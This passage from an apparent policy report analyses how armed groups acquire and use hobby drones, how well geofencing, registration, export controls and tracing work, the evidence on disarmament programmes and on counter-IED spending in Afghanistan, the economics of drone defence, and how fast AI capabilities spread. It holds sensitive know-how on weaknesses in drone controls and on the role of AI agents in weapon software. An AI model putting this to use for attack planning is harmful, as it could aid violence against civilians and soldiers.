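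In several cases, armed groups received in-person training shortly before they used drones. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, the FLA's drone team flew its first one-way attacks, against Russian and Malian forces at Tinzaouaten. The reporters could not determine which Ukrainians were involved, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts found that 13 Islamic State trainers travelled from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin in late 2024, around the time of the West African branch's first armed drone attack.

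Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM gained anything from the Ukrainian course. JNIM made its first drone attack in September 2023, at about the time the separatists were in training, so it must have learned the basics elsewhere. Dass believes that Hussein Ghulam, an FLA officer who had worked with drones and joined JNIM in mid-2024, probably improved the group's skills.

These cases resemble Al-Qaeda's decision to send operatives to Hezbollah to learn suicide bombing in the 1990s. They may overstate the effect of teaching, because groups that seek out instructors are already determined to use the weapon. A better test would compare groups that wanted training and got it with groups that were refused, but nobody outside the groups knows which ones were refused.

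Drone skills have also spread from Ukraine to other fighters. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports from late 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence supplied about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian rebel group that overthrew the Assad government that December. UNMAS cites reports that members of Mexican and Colombian criminal groups volunteered for Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Mexican cartels have also hired former Colombian soldiers for their explosives skills, so some of the expertise in Latin America is local.

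Demand for drones also rose. UNMAS thinks the spread of drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 was probably linked to the suspension of a ceasefire that March. The armed groups there mainly want to control drug-trafficking and mining routes. In Africa, at least 31 governments have acquired drones. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Dass that government drone strikes may have pushed insurgents to use drones too.

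The most advanced programmes are the result of state support. Hezbollah flew an Iranian-type drone over Israel in 2004, long before hobby quadcopters were common. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have drones with an estimated range of 1,500 kilometres or more. Hobbyists cannot buy anything comparable, and CTC Sentinel attributes the Houthis' capability mainly to Iranian help. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* also links the type of drone that African groups acquire to outside support, the territory they hold and their members' technical knowledge.

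Gilli and Gilli predicted in 2016 that drone warfare would spread slowly. They had mainly military drones in mind, and argued that besides the aircraft, an effective force needs industry, trained crews, reliable communications, bases and commanders who can act on what the drones find.

Hobby drone manufacturers do much of the technical work by selling a stable aircraft, a video link and satellite navigation in one box. This makes a first attack relatively easy, as the 469 groups in ACLED's data show. Organisation still limits what a group can do after that. The Islamic State had its committee and forms, the FLA set up a separate drone team called Unit 6, and HTS created a specialised drone brigade with its own production facilities. All three also had territory where they could experiment.

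Low prices were necessary for the spread, since few gangs would have bought quadcopters at the price of military aircraft. But they do not explain why Colombia's surge came in 2024 rather than 2018, or why al-Shabaab waited. Skills, motives, outside help and territory explain those differences better, although the available cases do not show how much each contributed.

### Limits built into the drone

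Drone makers can program their aircraft not to fly in certain places, which is called *geofencing*. It normally protects airports, military bases and stadiums. In the spring of 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, extended its no-fly zones to large parts of Iraq and Syria. That May it also announced that owners would have to activate their drones through its website. Without activation, a drone could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres high, compared with a typical range of more than three miles.

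Reported sightings of Islamic State drones fell to seven in September 2017. DJI's limits may have contributed, but the group was also losing Mosul and Raqqa. That summer, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who managed the drone supply. The group reportedly got around an earlier no-fly zone over Mosul, and it built some of its own drones.

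One soldier's account suggests that DJI's no-fly zones did little at first. In June 2017, about two months after news of the zones, a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists to expect 15 or 16 drone bombings that day. No-fly zones could also ground friendly forces' drones, since Iraqi troops were flying similar ones against the Islamic State.

Geofencing does even less to protect a village or a rival gang's camp, because no manufacturer's map marks these places as off limits. Paterson and Khalil add that malicious users can disable the restrictions. Rules in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan nevertheless rely on built-in safety features, which probably stop careless hobbyists more often than determined attackers.

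Manufacturers are a strong control point in principle. DJI alone has about 70% of the world's consumer market, so one company can tighten or loosen the limits on most hobby drones. In November 2025 DJI announced that it would remove its hard geofencing worldwide and show pilots warnings instead. A month later the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on a list that blocks sales of its new products in the United States. The ban will reduce American dependence on DJI, but it does not address drone use in Colombia or Mali. If it moves buyers to many smaller makers, it could make the industry harder to regulate.

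Researchers could estimate the effect of geofencing by comparing drone incursions at airports before and after the change to warnings, allowing for the growth in the number of drones.

### Registration and remote identification

A registry links a drone to its owner. With *remote identification*, the drone also broadcasts its identity and position by radio while it flies, so police can look up the identity in the registry.

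According to Colombia's aviation authority, the number of registered drones grew from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025, and the number of registered pilots grew from 12 in 2023 to 4,497 in 2025. Attacks rose over the same years. This does not show that registration fails, because the lawful market was growing quickly and armed groups have no reason to register. Colombia also had no general registration requirement to enforce. A government bill introduced in July 2025 would make registration and remote identification compulsory and make it a crime to arm a drone, but the Senate was still reviewing it that October. Meanwhile, most drones under 25 kilograms needed no authorisation to fly.

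The United States already had remote identification rules in 2024, when officials reported some 350 drone intrusions at about 100 American military installations. Paterson and Khalil note that weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators. Remote identification cannot detect a drone whose owner disables the broadcast equipment or never installs it. It can still help guards once most lawful pilots comply, because a drone that broadcasts nothing then stands out. The number of intrusions does not measure the rules' deterrent effect, because it does not include people who obeyed them and stayed away.

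Diálogo Américas' *Drones* describes Latin American governments as moving from traditional regulation towards operational measures against drones.

### Export controls, tracing and UN guidance

China makes most of the world's hobby drones and many of their parts, so its export rules could in theory affect buyers everywhere. In April 2022 the Chinese drone maker DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine. From September 2023 China required licences to export some high-performance drones and certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. It also banned exporters from selling abroad any civilian drone that they knew was for military use.

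Thousands of DJI drones have nonetheless flown in the war in Ukraine. Six months after the licensing rules began, the Ukrainian army could still buy FPV drones for a few hundred dollars, so the rules had not made them expensive. Most of the recorded growth in drone attacks in Colombia and the Sahel also came after September 2023. The rules left enough drones on the market for attacks to multiply, though this evidence does not show how many more drones armed groups would have obtained without the rules.

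An export licence covers the first sale abroad, but armed groups usually buy several steps later. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, followed nine Islamic State drones to seven retailers that were based in, or ran websites from, Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. An exporter in China would have seen only an ordinary shipment to a distributor. An Indian website sold one of the nine drones in August 2016, someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and investigators found it in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. Software can disguise a user's location, so the activation may have taken place elsewhere.

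Controls on parts face the same difficulty. UN experts found parts from abroad in the Houthis' long-range Samad-3, despite an arms embargo on the group. HTS used 3D printing and clandestine suppliers to make drones in Idlib, north-western Syria. Paterson and Khalil consider 3D printing the easiest way for extremists with little money to improve a drone, because printers and designs are widely available.

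Tracing has the best evidence of practical use, though only on a small scale. The investigators found that the Islamic State had returned to the same retailers over a long period, so a warning to one shop could have interrupted later purchases. But none of those seven retailers was among the nine companies in the brothers' case. The group used at least 16 suppliers in at least seven countries, so tracing one supply route left the others open.

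Sellers could have noticed some warning signs without any tracing. If a rule or an industry code had required it, the company might have called the police about twelve identical orders in one day to a town near a war zone. A reporting duty for drone sellers, like Europe's for sellers of explosives precursors, would not depend on the drone's software, but it would be hard to enforce because there are so many small retailers.

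Investigators in Africa have less evidence. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine where the Sahelian groups got their drones, though experts told them that smugglers bring commercial models into the desert for conversion. Allen (2025), a consultant at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, suggests that the illicit trade in drone parts deserves more study. In September 2024 security forces in Puntland, in northern Somalia, arrested seven men and seized commercial drones modified to carry explosives. The forces believed the Houthis had sent the drones to al-Shabaab.

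International guidance on terrorist use of drones is voluntary. In 2019 the Global Counterterrorism Forum, a group of governments that works outside the UN, adopted the Berlin Memorandum, which has more than two dozen recommendations, such as including drones in routine risk assessments. In December 2023 the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which are also non-binding.

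Neither document sets penalties or requires governments to change their laws. Dass found in October 2025 that African governments still lacked counter-drone equipment and needed stronger laws. The guidance may have helped some officials prepare, but no study has measured its effect on attacks.

### Drones that need no radio link

Most armed hobby drones depend on a radio link with a pilot, which defenders can detect or jam and sometimes use to find the pilot. The FLA has already avoided jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which exchange signals with the pilot along a thin cable, but these drones still need a skilled pilot.

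*Onboard autonomy* means that software on the drone navigates or aims without the pilot's help. Simple forms are old. Many commercial drones can follow a programmed route by satellite navigation, and the Houthis' long-range drones fly to distant targets in much the same way. Newer software can steer by camera images when satellite signals fail, or follow a target the pilot has picked and complete the last part of the attack alone. The most advanced software also chooses the target.

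By late 2026 Russia and Ukraine were the main users of cheap drones that can use AI to track and strike a target. Other states are acquiring autonomous drones too. In 2025, for example, Colombia's defence ministry presented a domestically made attack drone with an autonomous mode.

There is much less evidence of armed groups using autonomous drones, and well-documented cases are rare apart from the Houthis' programmed flights. Rassler knew of no case in which the Islamic State had used autonomous or pre-programmed drones, and UNMAS describes the drones of Colombia's armed groups in 2026 as mainly remotely operated. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video from Mali in which a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but it is unclear from that phrase whether software or a pilot was steering at that moment.

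One reason, according to Paterson and Khalil, is that writing the software takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it. But a group can instead buy the software, copy it or get it from a sponsor. AI agents can also now do much of the coding, though they cannot supply a test range or explosives. Assisted navigation and object recognition already make drones easier for ordinary users to fly.

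Autonomy would therefore reduce the need for training, which has probably slowed the spread of armed drones more than any other requirement. If software can fly the final approach, a group may not need a month-long course or a handful of expert pilots. Territory would also matter less, because recruits would need less room to practise. A shorter course saves a newcomer weeks and reduces the number of people who might inform the police, whereas a cheaper airframe saves a few hundred dollars.

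Autonomy weakens some of the existing controls. Jamming the pilot's signal does not affect a drone that no longer needs it, although jamming satellite navigation can still disrupt one that follows coordinates. Police cannot trace the signal to the pilot if the drone sends none. Geofencing and remote identification work only if the software on board includes them, and people who write or copy flight software can leave them out. Export controls could shift to the small computers and cameras that autonomous drones use, but phones, toys and factory equipment contain similar parts, so the lawful market for them is far larger than the drone market.

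Tracing has lost less of its effectiveness than the other controls, because a recovered computer board may still have a serial number and a sales history. The software that makes the board a weapon has neither, and a sponsor can send copies to any number of groups at almost no cost.

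## Reducing demand for weapons and the damage they do

Restrictions on rifles, fertiliser and drones all left determined buyers with alternatives. Small Arms Survey (2006) argued that measures against the supply of small arms have little chance of lasting success while demand stays constant, because new supplies arrive through other channels. To reduce demand, aid agencies have mostly worked on the motives of former fighters, while the United States spent tens of billions of dollars protecting its troops from home-made bombs.

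### Means and motivation

The researchers Jurgen Brauer and Robert Muggah divide the demand for small arms into means, which are whatever enables a person or group to obtain a weapon, and motivation, which is the wish to have one. Someone may want a rifle but be unable to afford it, or have the money but no interest in owning one. Muggah's *Diagnosing Demand* (2004), a study of Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea, counts money prices, non-money prices and the resources available to individuals and groups as means. Non-money prices include searching for a seller and risking arrest, so means cover much of the full cost of use.

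When guns get cheaper, more people can afford one, but the number who want one stays the same. In a hypothetical district of 100 adults, 60 want a gun and 30 can afford one. If wanting a gun is unrelated to being able to afford one, 18 people own a gun, and a price cut that doubles the number who can afford one raises that to 36. In an otherwise identical district where only ten adults want a gun, the same cut raises the number of owners from three to six.

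Motivation is hard to measure because it leaves few records. Killicoat used proxies for it, such as the homicide rate, and found no significant relation between them and rifle prices. Many other studies count the guns people already hold. Fitzpatrick, in a paper for the German peace research institute BICC, concedes that what he calls small arms demand should more properly be called prevalence. Prevalence may be the right measure for studying harm, since a gun can kill whether or not its owner would buy it again. But it's a poor measure of motivation, because a country with millions of rifles left over from an old war has a high prevalence even if nobody there would buy one today.

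*Gun-running in Papua New Guinea* (Alpers 2005) quotes a survey by Muggah in the country's Southern Highlands. Of the respondents, 75% gave protection from enemies as their reason for owning a firearm, 25% gave payback (retaliation or compensation) and 4% reported having a gun for crime. Over 60% would have bought firearms if they could. The 4% is probably too low, since people have good reason to hide crimes from an interviewer, but the answers on protection are plausible, and 66% said that guns made them safer.

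If people want guns mainly for protection from armed neighbours, each household that gets a rifle gives others a reason to get one. Disarming one village leaves it exposed to the others, so its people want guns more than before. A disarmament campaign there has to reach all sides at about the same time, or protect those who give up their weapons first.

Uganda tried and failed to disarm Karamoja, a cattle-herding region in the north-east. In *Crisis in Karamoja*, Bevan (2008) gives an average price of 400,000 Ugandan shillings, about $250, for a Kalashnikov-type rifle across the districts covered, and infers from low prices in southern Sudan that arms and ammunition were crossing the border. An owner whose rifle the army took could therefore look for another in a market that Uganda did not control.

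The $250 is almost three times Killicoat's figure of $86 for Uganda in 2001–05. Confiscation may have made rifles scarcer, or people may have been trying harder to replace the ones they had lost. As in Iraq, the price is not enough to tell which, and the two surveys may not have covered the same places. Bevan judged the campaign a failure, which suggests that any scarcity did not last or did not matter much. Campaigns of this kind do not address people's reasons for having guns.

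### Programmes for former fighters

Most peace settlements now include a programme of disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration. Fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units and receive help returning to civilian life, usually money, training or goods. Planners expect a decent income to make former fighters less willing to take up arms again. This idea has some support from surveys of former combatants in Liberia and Colombia, which identified poverty, unemployment, exclusion and fears about security as the main reasons people might go back to fighting (reviewed in Morel and Lulseged, 2025, *Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups*).

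Sierra Leone's programme after its civil war, which ended in 2002, is often called a success. *Disarmament Demobilisation and Reintegration in Sierra Leone* reports that 72,490 combatants disarmed, 63,545 took part in reintegration, and peace had held for six years. But peace can last for many reasons, including the defeat of one side, so the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein looked for the programme's effect on individuals. They surveyed former fighters and matched those who had taken part with similar fighters who had not enrolled or had not finished.

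Humphreys and Weinstein's estimates of the programme's effect on economic and political reintegration centred on zero, but they warned that this did not show the programme had no effect. About 90% of former fighters had enrolled, so the remaining tenth were an unusual group to compare them with. Some may have stayed away because they already had work or family support. If so, they would have done well without help, and the comparison would hide any benefit to those who enrolled.

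A bureaucratic failure in Burundi gave researchers a better comparison. In *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* (2012), Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii studied rebels who had demobilised after the civil war of 1993–2004, which killed about 300,000 people. Nearly all of them received an allowance in instalments over 18 months. The main benefit was a package worth up to 600,000 Burundian francs (about $1,200 in purchasing power). Recipients could choose schooling, vocational training or help starting a business, and 96% chose the business help. They received training and goods, such as stock for a shop or a motorcycle taxi, but no cash.

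In 2006 the administrators divided the country among three aid organisations. Two began work by the end of the year. The third, Africare, was slow to set up in the central provinces and then fell into a contract dispute, so former rebels there had to wait until August 2007. A version of *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* that appeared as a thesis chapter uses this delay to compare former rebels in the central provinces with those elsewhere who resembled them in 14 respects. It draws on interviews with fewer than 400 former rebels in June and July 2007, just before the delay ended. The fighters had not caused the delay, so the comparison avoided the problem that weakened the Sierra Leone study.

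Some men in the central provinces had already received their packages in an earlier phase, so the delay affected only 53% of those entitled to help. A simple comparison between regions would therefore understate the programme's effect, so the researchers divided the difference between regions by 0.53. This turns a raw gap of 18 percentage points, for example, into 34. They treated the corrected figure as an upper limit and the raw one as a lower limit.

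The programme cut the share of former rebels living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points, a large gain for a few months' help. The political results were much weaker. Men with access to the programme were modestly more likely to say that civilian life was better than life as a combatant, but they were no more satisfied with the peace process and did not view the government more favourably.

Both results have limitations. The researchers adjusted for 14 characteristics, but the central provinces may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways. The programme had run for well under a year in most places, and attitudes may take longer to change than incomes. The largest rebel movement had also won the 2005 elections and its leader had become president, so many of the former rebels lived under a government formed by their own side. This may have left little room for a business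 grant to improve their opinion of it.

The best evidence that a programme can reduce willingness to fight comes from Liberia. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered a random selection of them farm training, counselling, and the tools and supplies needed to start farming. Fourteen months after it ended, the men who had accepted were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war.

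The men who never received their farming supplies, and were expecting a later cash payment instead, cut back their illicit and mercenary activities the most. This comparison is less secure than the main one unless chance also decided who missed out on the supplies. But the result makes sense, because a man who has already received everything has less to lose by leaving for a war than one who would forfeit a payment next month. Blattman and Annan conclude that men respond to quite small changes in pay for peaceful work, particularly when the reward is still to come. Training without supplies or money seemed to achieve little.

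Morel and Lulseged report that the programme modestly reduced illicit activity among the Liberian men but had no significant effect on their attitudes to violence and democracy, their antisocial behaviour or their involvement in the community. It appears to have worked by making the men lose more income if they went to fight. In practice that counts as reduced demand, but it might not last if mercenaries' pay rose or a harvest failed.

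Liberia's larger UN programme had weaker results. One analysis found that men who completed it were more likely to have a livelihood, but not more likely to earn above the poverty line. A second analysis of the same data estimated that completing it raised income by roughly 10%, but most of its estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only about a quarter of the former fighters had enrolled by the time of the survey, and they had chosen to do so, which raises the same doubt as in Sierra Leone.

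Studies that compare individuals can also miss one of the main purposes of such programmes, which is to persuade a whole group to stop fighting. In December 2003 a Liberian rebel told a reporter that he had come without his mortar, to see what the UN was paying. "If they don't give good money, I will not give the rocket," he said. *Buying Peace*, a later study of the payments in Burundi, reports that the FNL laid down its weapons in 2009 in exchange for a reintegration programme for its members. The FNL was a smaller rebel group that had stayed outside the earlier peace process. If the offer helped to bring about the settlement, it reduced violence by everyone in the group, including members who never took part in the programme, so comparing participants with non-participants would not show the effect.

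### Who the programmes miss

The Sierra Leone survey found that reintegration support was ineffective for former fighters who were better educated, more senior or ideologically motivated. Members of the most abusive units had the most difficulty gaining acceptance from their communities. Those are the people who can organise a new armed group, and a small business may not tempt a commander who used to control a diamond mine or lead a movement. Most of the careful studies come from poor countries and from wars in which ideology, religion or ethnicity divided the sides less deeply than elsewhere. They are therefore a weak guide to how well a programme would work on a committed jihadist, or on a cartel member who earns far more than an aid agency could offer.

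Some programmes have had unwanted effects. In Aceh, Indonesia, a scheme gave grants to areas affected by the conflict, and people in participating villages became less accepting of former combatants. The researchers thought former combatants might have taken money meant for civilians, or that the scheme had given villagers the confidence to resist their demands. In Sierra Leone, a randomised trial tested village forums at which victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The forums increased forgiveness and participation in community organisations, but also worsened depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

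Morel and Lulseged judge the evidence too thin for strong recommendations. They suggest testing which parts of a combined programme are effective, and think that people still deeply involved in violence may need intensive, narrowly targeted help. The Liberian trial supports that view, because it dealt with men who were already breaking the law. It would be a mistake to extend the findings to people who have never fought, such as a lone plotter who has just bought a drone. Such a person would also have to be identified before anyone could enrol them in a programme.

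### Bombs in Afghanistan, 2006–2014

Defence has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify the attacker or understand their motives. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) examines what the United States and its allies gained from their defences against home-made bombs in Afghanistan. The United States spent about $4 billion a year on research and development to counter these bombs, and from 2007 it allocated another $50 billion to bomb-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. Jammers that block radio-controlled triggers cost $2.3 billion.

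The researchers obtained newly declassified military records of 94,679 bomb events between January 2006 and November 2014, including the place, time, target and outcome of each. The bomb exploded in 36,681 cases (39%). Troops found and cleared 43,420 bombs that insurgents had already planted, and seized another 14,578 bombs or stores of bomb material before anyone could plant them.

Trebbi and colleagues asked whether bombs became less likely to explode, and whether those that exploded became less likely to kill or wound anyone. They compared bombs within the same small area and the same month of the year, because fighting in Afghanistan is seasonal and concentrated in the south and east. If the equipment was improving faster than the bombs, both rates should have fallen over the nine years.

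One statistical model showed no significant trend in the share of bombs that exploded, and another showed a slight increase, equivalent to a rise from 37% to 40%. The chance that an explosion caused casualties among coalition troops did not change significantly, though the best estimate was a small increase, equivalent to a rise from 30% to 32.5%. The results were similar when the researchers used weekly averages for each district instead of individual bombs.

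The raw figures look much worse, with about three-quarters of explosions causing casualties by the end of the period. The share rose mainly because different forces were being attacked. From 2010 Afghan forces, who usually travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, gradually replaced coalition troops as targets. Around 75% of explosions that hit Afghan army units without coalition support caused casualties, compared with about 50% for units with it. Supported units had better equipment and advice, though they may also have taken on different missions.

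Insurgents found cheap ways around new equipment. When jammers blocked radio triggers, they switched to another kind that cost about the same. Canadian troops received heavily armoured vehicles that withstood the usual bombs, so the Taliban used larger bombs. After metal detectors became common, they built bombs that the detectors often missed. Most of these defences worked at first, and Trebbi and colleagues think the insurgents' adaptation is the most likely reason the gains did not last.

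Bombs were also less effective in winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. The researchers suggest that the most capable bomb-makers were among them. If so, the insurgents' success depended on a limited number of skilled people as well as on cheap parts.

The evidence for adaptation is indirect. The researchers spent more than two years trying to get data on which units had which equipment, but it remained too sensitive to release, so they cannot rule out that the equipment was poor value. Incomplete military records could also have hidden some progress. Some explosions went unreported, and if reporting improved over time, the recorded share of bombs that exploded would have risen even if the true share stayed constant. The two rates also miss some benefits, such as patrols that troops could make only because they had protected vehicles.

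### Would it have been worse without the spending?

An earlier version of the study, also called *Insurgent Learning*, includes a model of why a rich defender may make no headway. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017) represent the insurgents' attacking capability as *A* and the government's defensive capability as *D*. Each side's capability in one period depends on what it carried over from the last, what it learned from facing its opponent and what it newly invested:

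A₂ = αA₁ + γD₁ + insurgents' new investment

D₂ = αD₁ + ρA₁ + government's new investment

Chance that an attack succeeds = A / (A + D)

Here α is the share of a capability that lasts into the next period, γ is how much insurgents learn from each unit of the government's defences, and ρ is how much the government learns from each unit of the insurgents' capability.

In the model's two-period version, each side learns from the other's effort. The government's defensive effort, D₁, adds γD₁ to the insurgents' capability, a proportional gain of γD₁/A₁, where A₁ is the insurgents' attacking effort. The government's proportional gain is ρA₁/D₁. The chance of success stays constant when these gains are equal, which requires ρ/γ to equal (D₁/A₁)², the square of the ratio of the government's budget to the insurgents'. A government with ten times the insurgents' budget would therefore have to learn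 100 times as much per unit of the other side's effort. This is because the insurgents can learn from a large defensive effort, while the government has only a small attacking effort to learn from.

The 2017 version concluded that the spending was not necessarily wasteful, because bombs would probably have become more effective without it. The 2018 version more cautiously presents both this and pure waste as possibilities, since nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the spending.

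Trebbi and colleagues made a rough estimate of the defences' value by comparing coalition troops with the Afghan police, whose equipment hardly changed. Explosions became significantly more likely to cause casualties among the police over the period. If coalition troops had suffered the same trend, there would have been 849 more attacks that caused casualties. They put the cost of the defences at $80 billion or more, which is about $94 million for each such attack avoided. They valued a soldier's life at $10 million, a figure economists derive from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in the risk of death. On that basis, the benefit was about 10% of the cost if each attack would have harmed one soldier, and about 15% if it would have harmed one and a half.

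These percentages could be wrong in either direction. They count a wounded soldier as a life lost, which makes the benefit look too large. The police may also be a misleading comparison. If the Taliban built bigger bombs to defeat armoured vehicles and also used them against police trucks, the coalition's spending caused some of the rise in police casualties. However, the vehicles also protected troops in Iraq. If half of the $80 billion was for Iraq, the return in Afghanistan doubles to between 20% and 30%, which is still far below the cost.

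The Afghan defences probably reduced harm to coalition troops, but at a very high cost per casualty avoided. They do not seem to have discouraged the insurgents from using bombs, because attacks rose more than fivefold between 2007 and 2011. Defences can sometimes be improved for less money. Trebbi and colleagues point to a study of an American division in Vietnam, where most improvements came from trial and error in the field and needed no additional equipment, although the enemy adapted to those too.

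### The cost of stopping a drone

Small drones have revived the argument about expensive defence against cheap attack. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that drones costing a few thousand dollars have damaged tanks and other equipment worth millions in Ukraine, and that this disparity is changing the economics of combat. Some comparisons, like this one, set the price of the drone against the price of its target, and others set it against the price of the missile that shoots it down, but neither ratio is enough for a defender to decide whether to fire.

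Suppose, for example, that an attacker sends a $3,000 drone at a $4 million vehicle and that the drone has an even chance of destroying it. The defender can fire a $600,000 missile that stops the drone 90% of the time, or send up a small $6,000 interceptor drone that stops it 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, though the attacking drone's price is in line with The Cipher Brief's figure.

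| Defence | Cost of defence | Expected loss of vehicle | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One missile | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| One interceptor drone | $6,000 | $800,000 | $806,000 |
| Three interceptor drones | $18,000 | $128,000 | $146,000 |

The missile costs 200 times as much as the drone it destroys, yet firing it saves the defender $1.2 million. Three interceptor drones do far better if their chances of success are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, such as fog or a software fault, the second and third add little.

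The result changes with the target. If the same drone is flying at a $50,000 truck, the expected loss is only $25,000, and a $600,000 missile would save $22,500 of it. An interceptor drone would still be worthwhile, because it costs $6,000 and saves $15,000. In general, a shot pays for itself when

c < s × p × V

where *c* is the cost of the shot, *s* is the chance that it stops the drone, *p* is the chance that the drone would otherwise destroy its target and *V* is the value of the target. In this example, the missile is worth firing only to protect targets worth more than about $1.3 million, while the interceptor drone is worth using for anything worth more than $20,000.

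A target's value includes the people there. At the $10 million per life that Trebbi and colleagues used, a 10% chance that the drone will kill one soldier adds $1 million to the expected loss. That alone justifies firing the missile, even if the soldier is standing in an empty field.

Attackers can exploit the cost of defence by sending decoys. If two-thirds of the drones are decoys and the defender cannot tell them from armed ones, the average drone threatens a third as much damage. The missile then saves $600,000 on average, exactly what it costs. A defender who fires all 20 of its missiles at the first 20 drones also has none left to protect a hospital or a power station from the next. When replacements take months to arrive, the price of a missile therefore understates what the defender gives up by firing it. The price of an interceptor drone also leaves out the radar, pilots and training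 needed to use it, and a defender who faces only a few attacks a year spreads those costs over very few shots.

Even an effective defence may not make an attacker stop. If the attacker's only cost in the example is the $3,000 drone, and the attacker values the damage at what it costs the defender, attacking remains worthwhile until the defence stops 99.85% of drones, which few defences can do. But an armed group also has to find pilots, build or buy explosives and avoid arrest. If each attack costs it $100,000 in total, attacking is no longer worthwhile once the defence stops more than 95% of drones.

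## How fast AI agents are getting cheaper

AI agents get cheaper every year, unlike the people and secrecy that account for most of what an armed group might spend on a drone attack. The cost of an agent has four parts, which fall at different speeds. A developer has to train a model to the required capability, and a user then has to obtain the model, run it on a task and direct it well enough to get a useful result.

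### Training a model

Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and developers call the total the training compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown, who developed the idea of the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of training to two improvements. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. If *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance *p*:

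p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Reaching a given level of AI performance costs less over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The access effect lets more developers reach a fixed capability. The *performance effect* is the improvement in what a fixed budget can buy, which also helps the richest developers. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train, a start-up has $10 million and a large laboratory has $1 billion. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the start-up can afford the capability. But the laboratory can now train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, so it will probably discover the next capability first. Leading developers also keep raising their budgets, and the compute used for the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010.

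A leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one makes little practical difference. The same may be true of some misuse. If a fraud needs only a convincing email, a model that writes better emails adds little to the danger.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that developers needed half as much compute to match an earlier result after about 8.4 months. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.5 and 14.3 months. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. At these combined rates, the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of about 3.8 a year, so a $100 million training run would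 cost $1.8 million three years later.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released almost six months later, scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels that estimate speculative.

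The largest gains still come from spending more on training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It concludes that developers' own technical advances mostly fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. This lowers the cost of all but the most advanced capabilities for both ordinary customers and malicious users.

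### Obtaining a copy

Few users pay to train a model. Most buy hosted access or download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy once it is released. A stolen model is just as easy to copy. The access effect of cheaper training therefore matters mostly because it increases the number of developers who could release a dangerous model.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier shows how long a capability stays with the companies that host it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first public proprietary model to reach an open-weight model's score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

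On Epoch AI's own index, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months for the period from January 2026. The previous measurement, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates to October 2025, was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

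| What was compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, American models only (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

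The figure for cyber capability is the most relevant to misuse, and it suggests an adaptation buffer of about half a year. The buffer may be longer, because laboratories can develop a capability before they sell access to it, but defenders outside the laboratory can use the extra time only if they know about the capability. The figure is also an average across skills, so an open-weight model could match the frontier sooner on the one skill an attacker needs.

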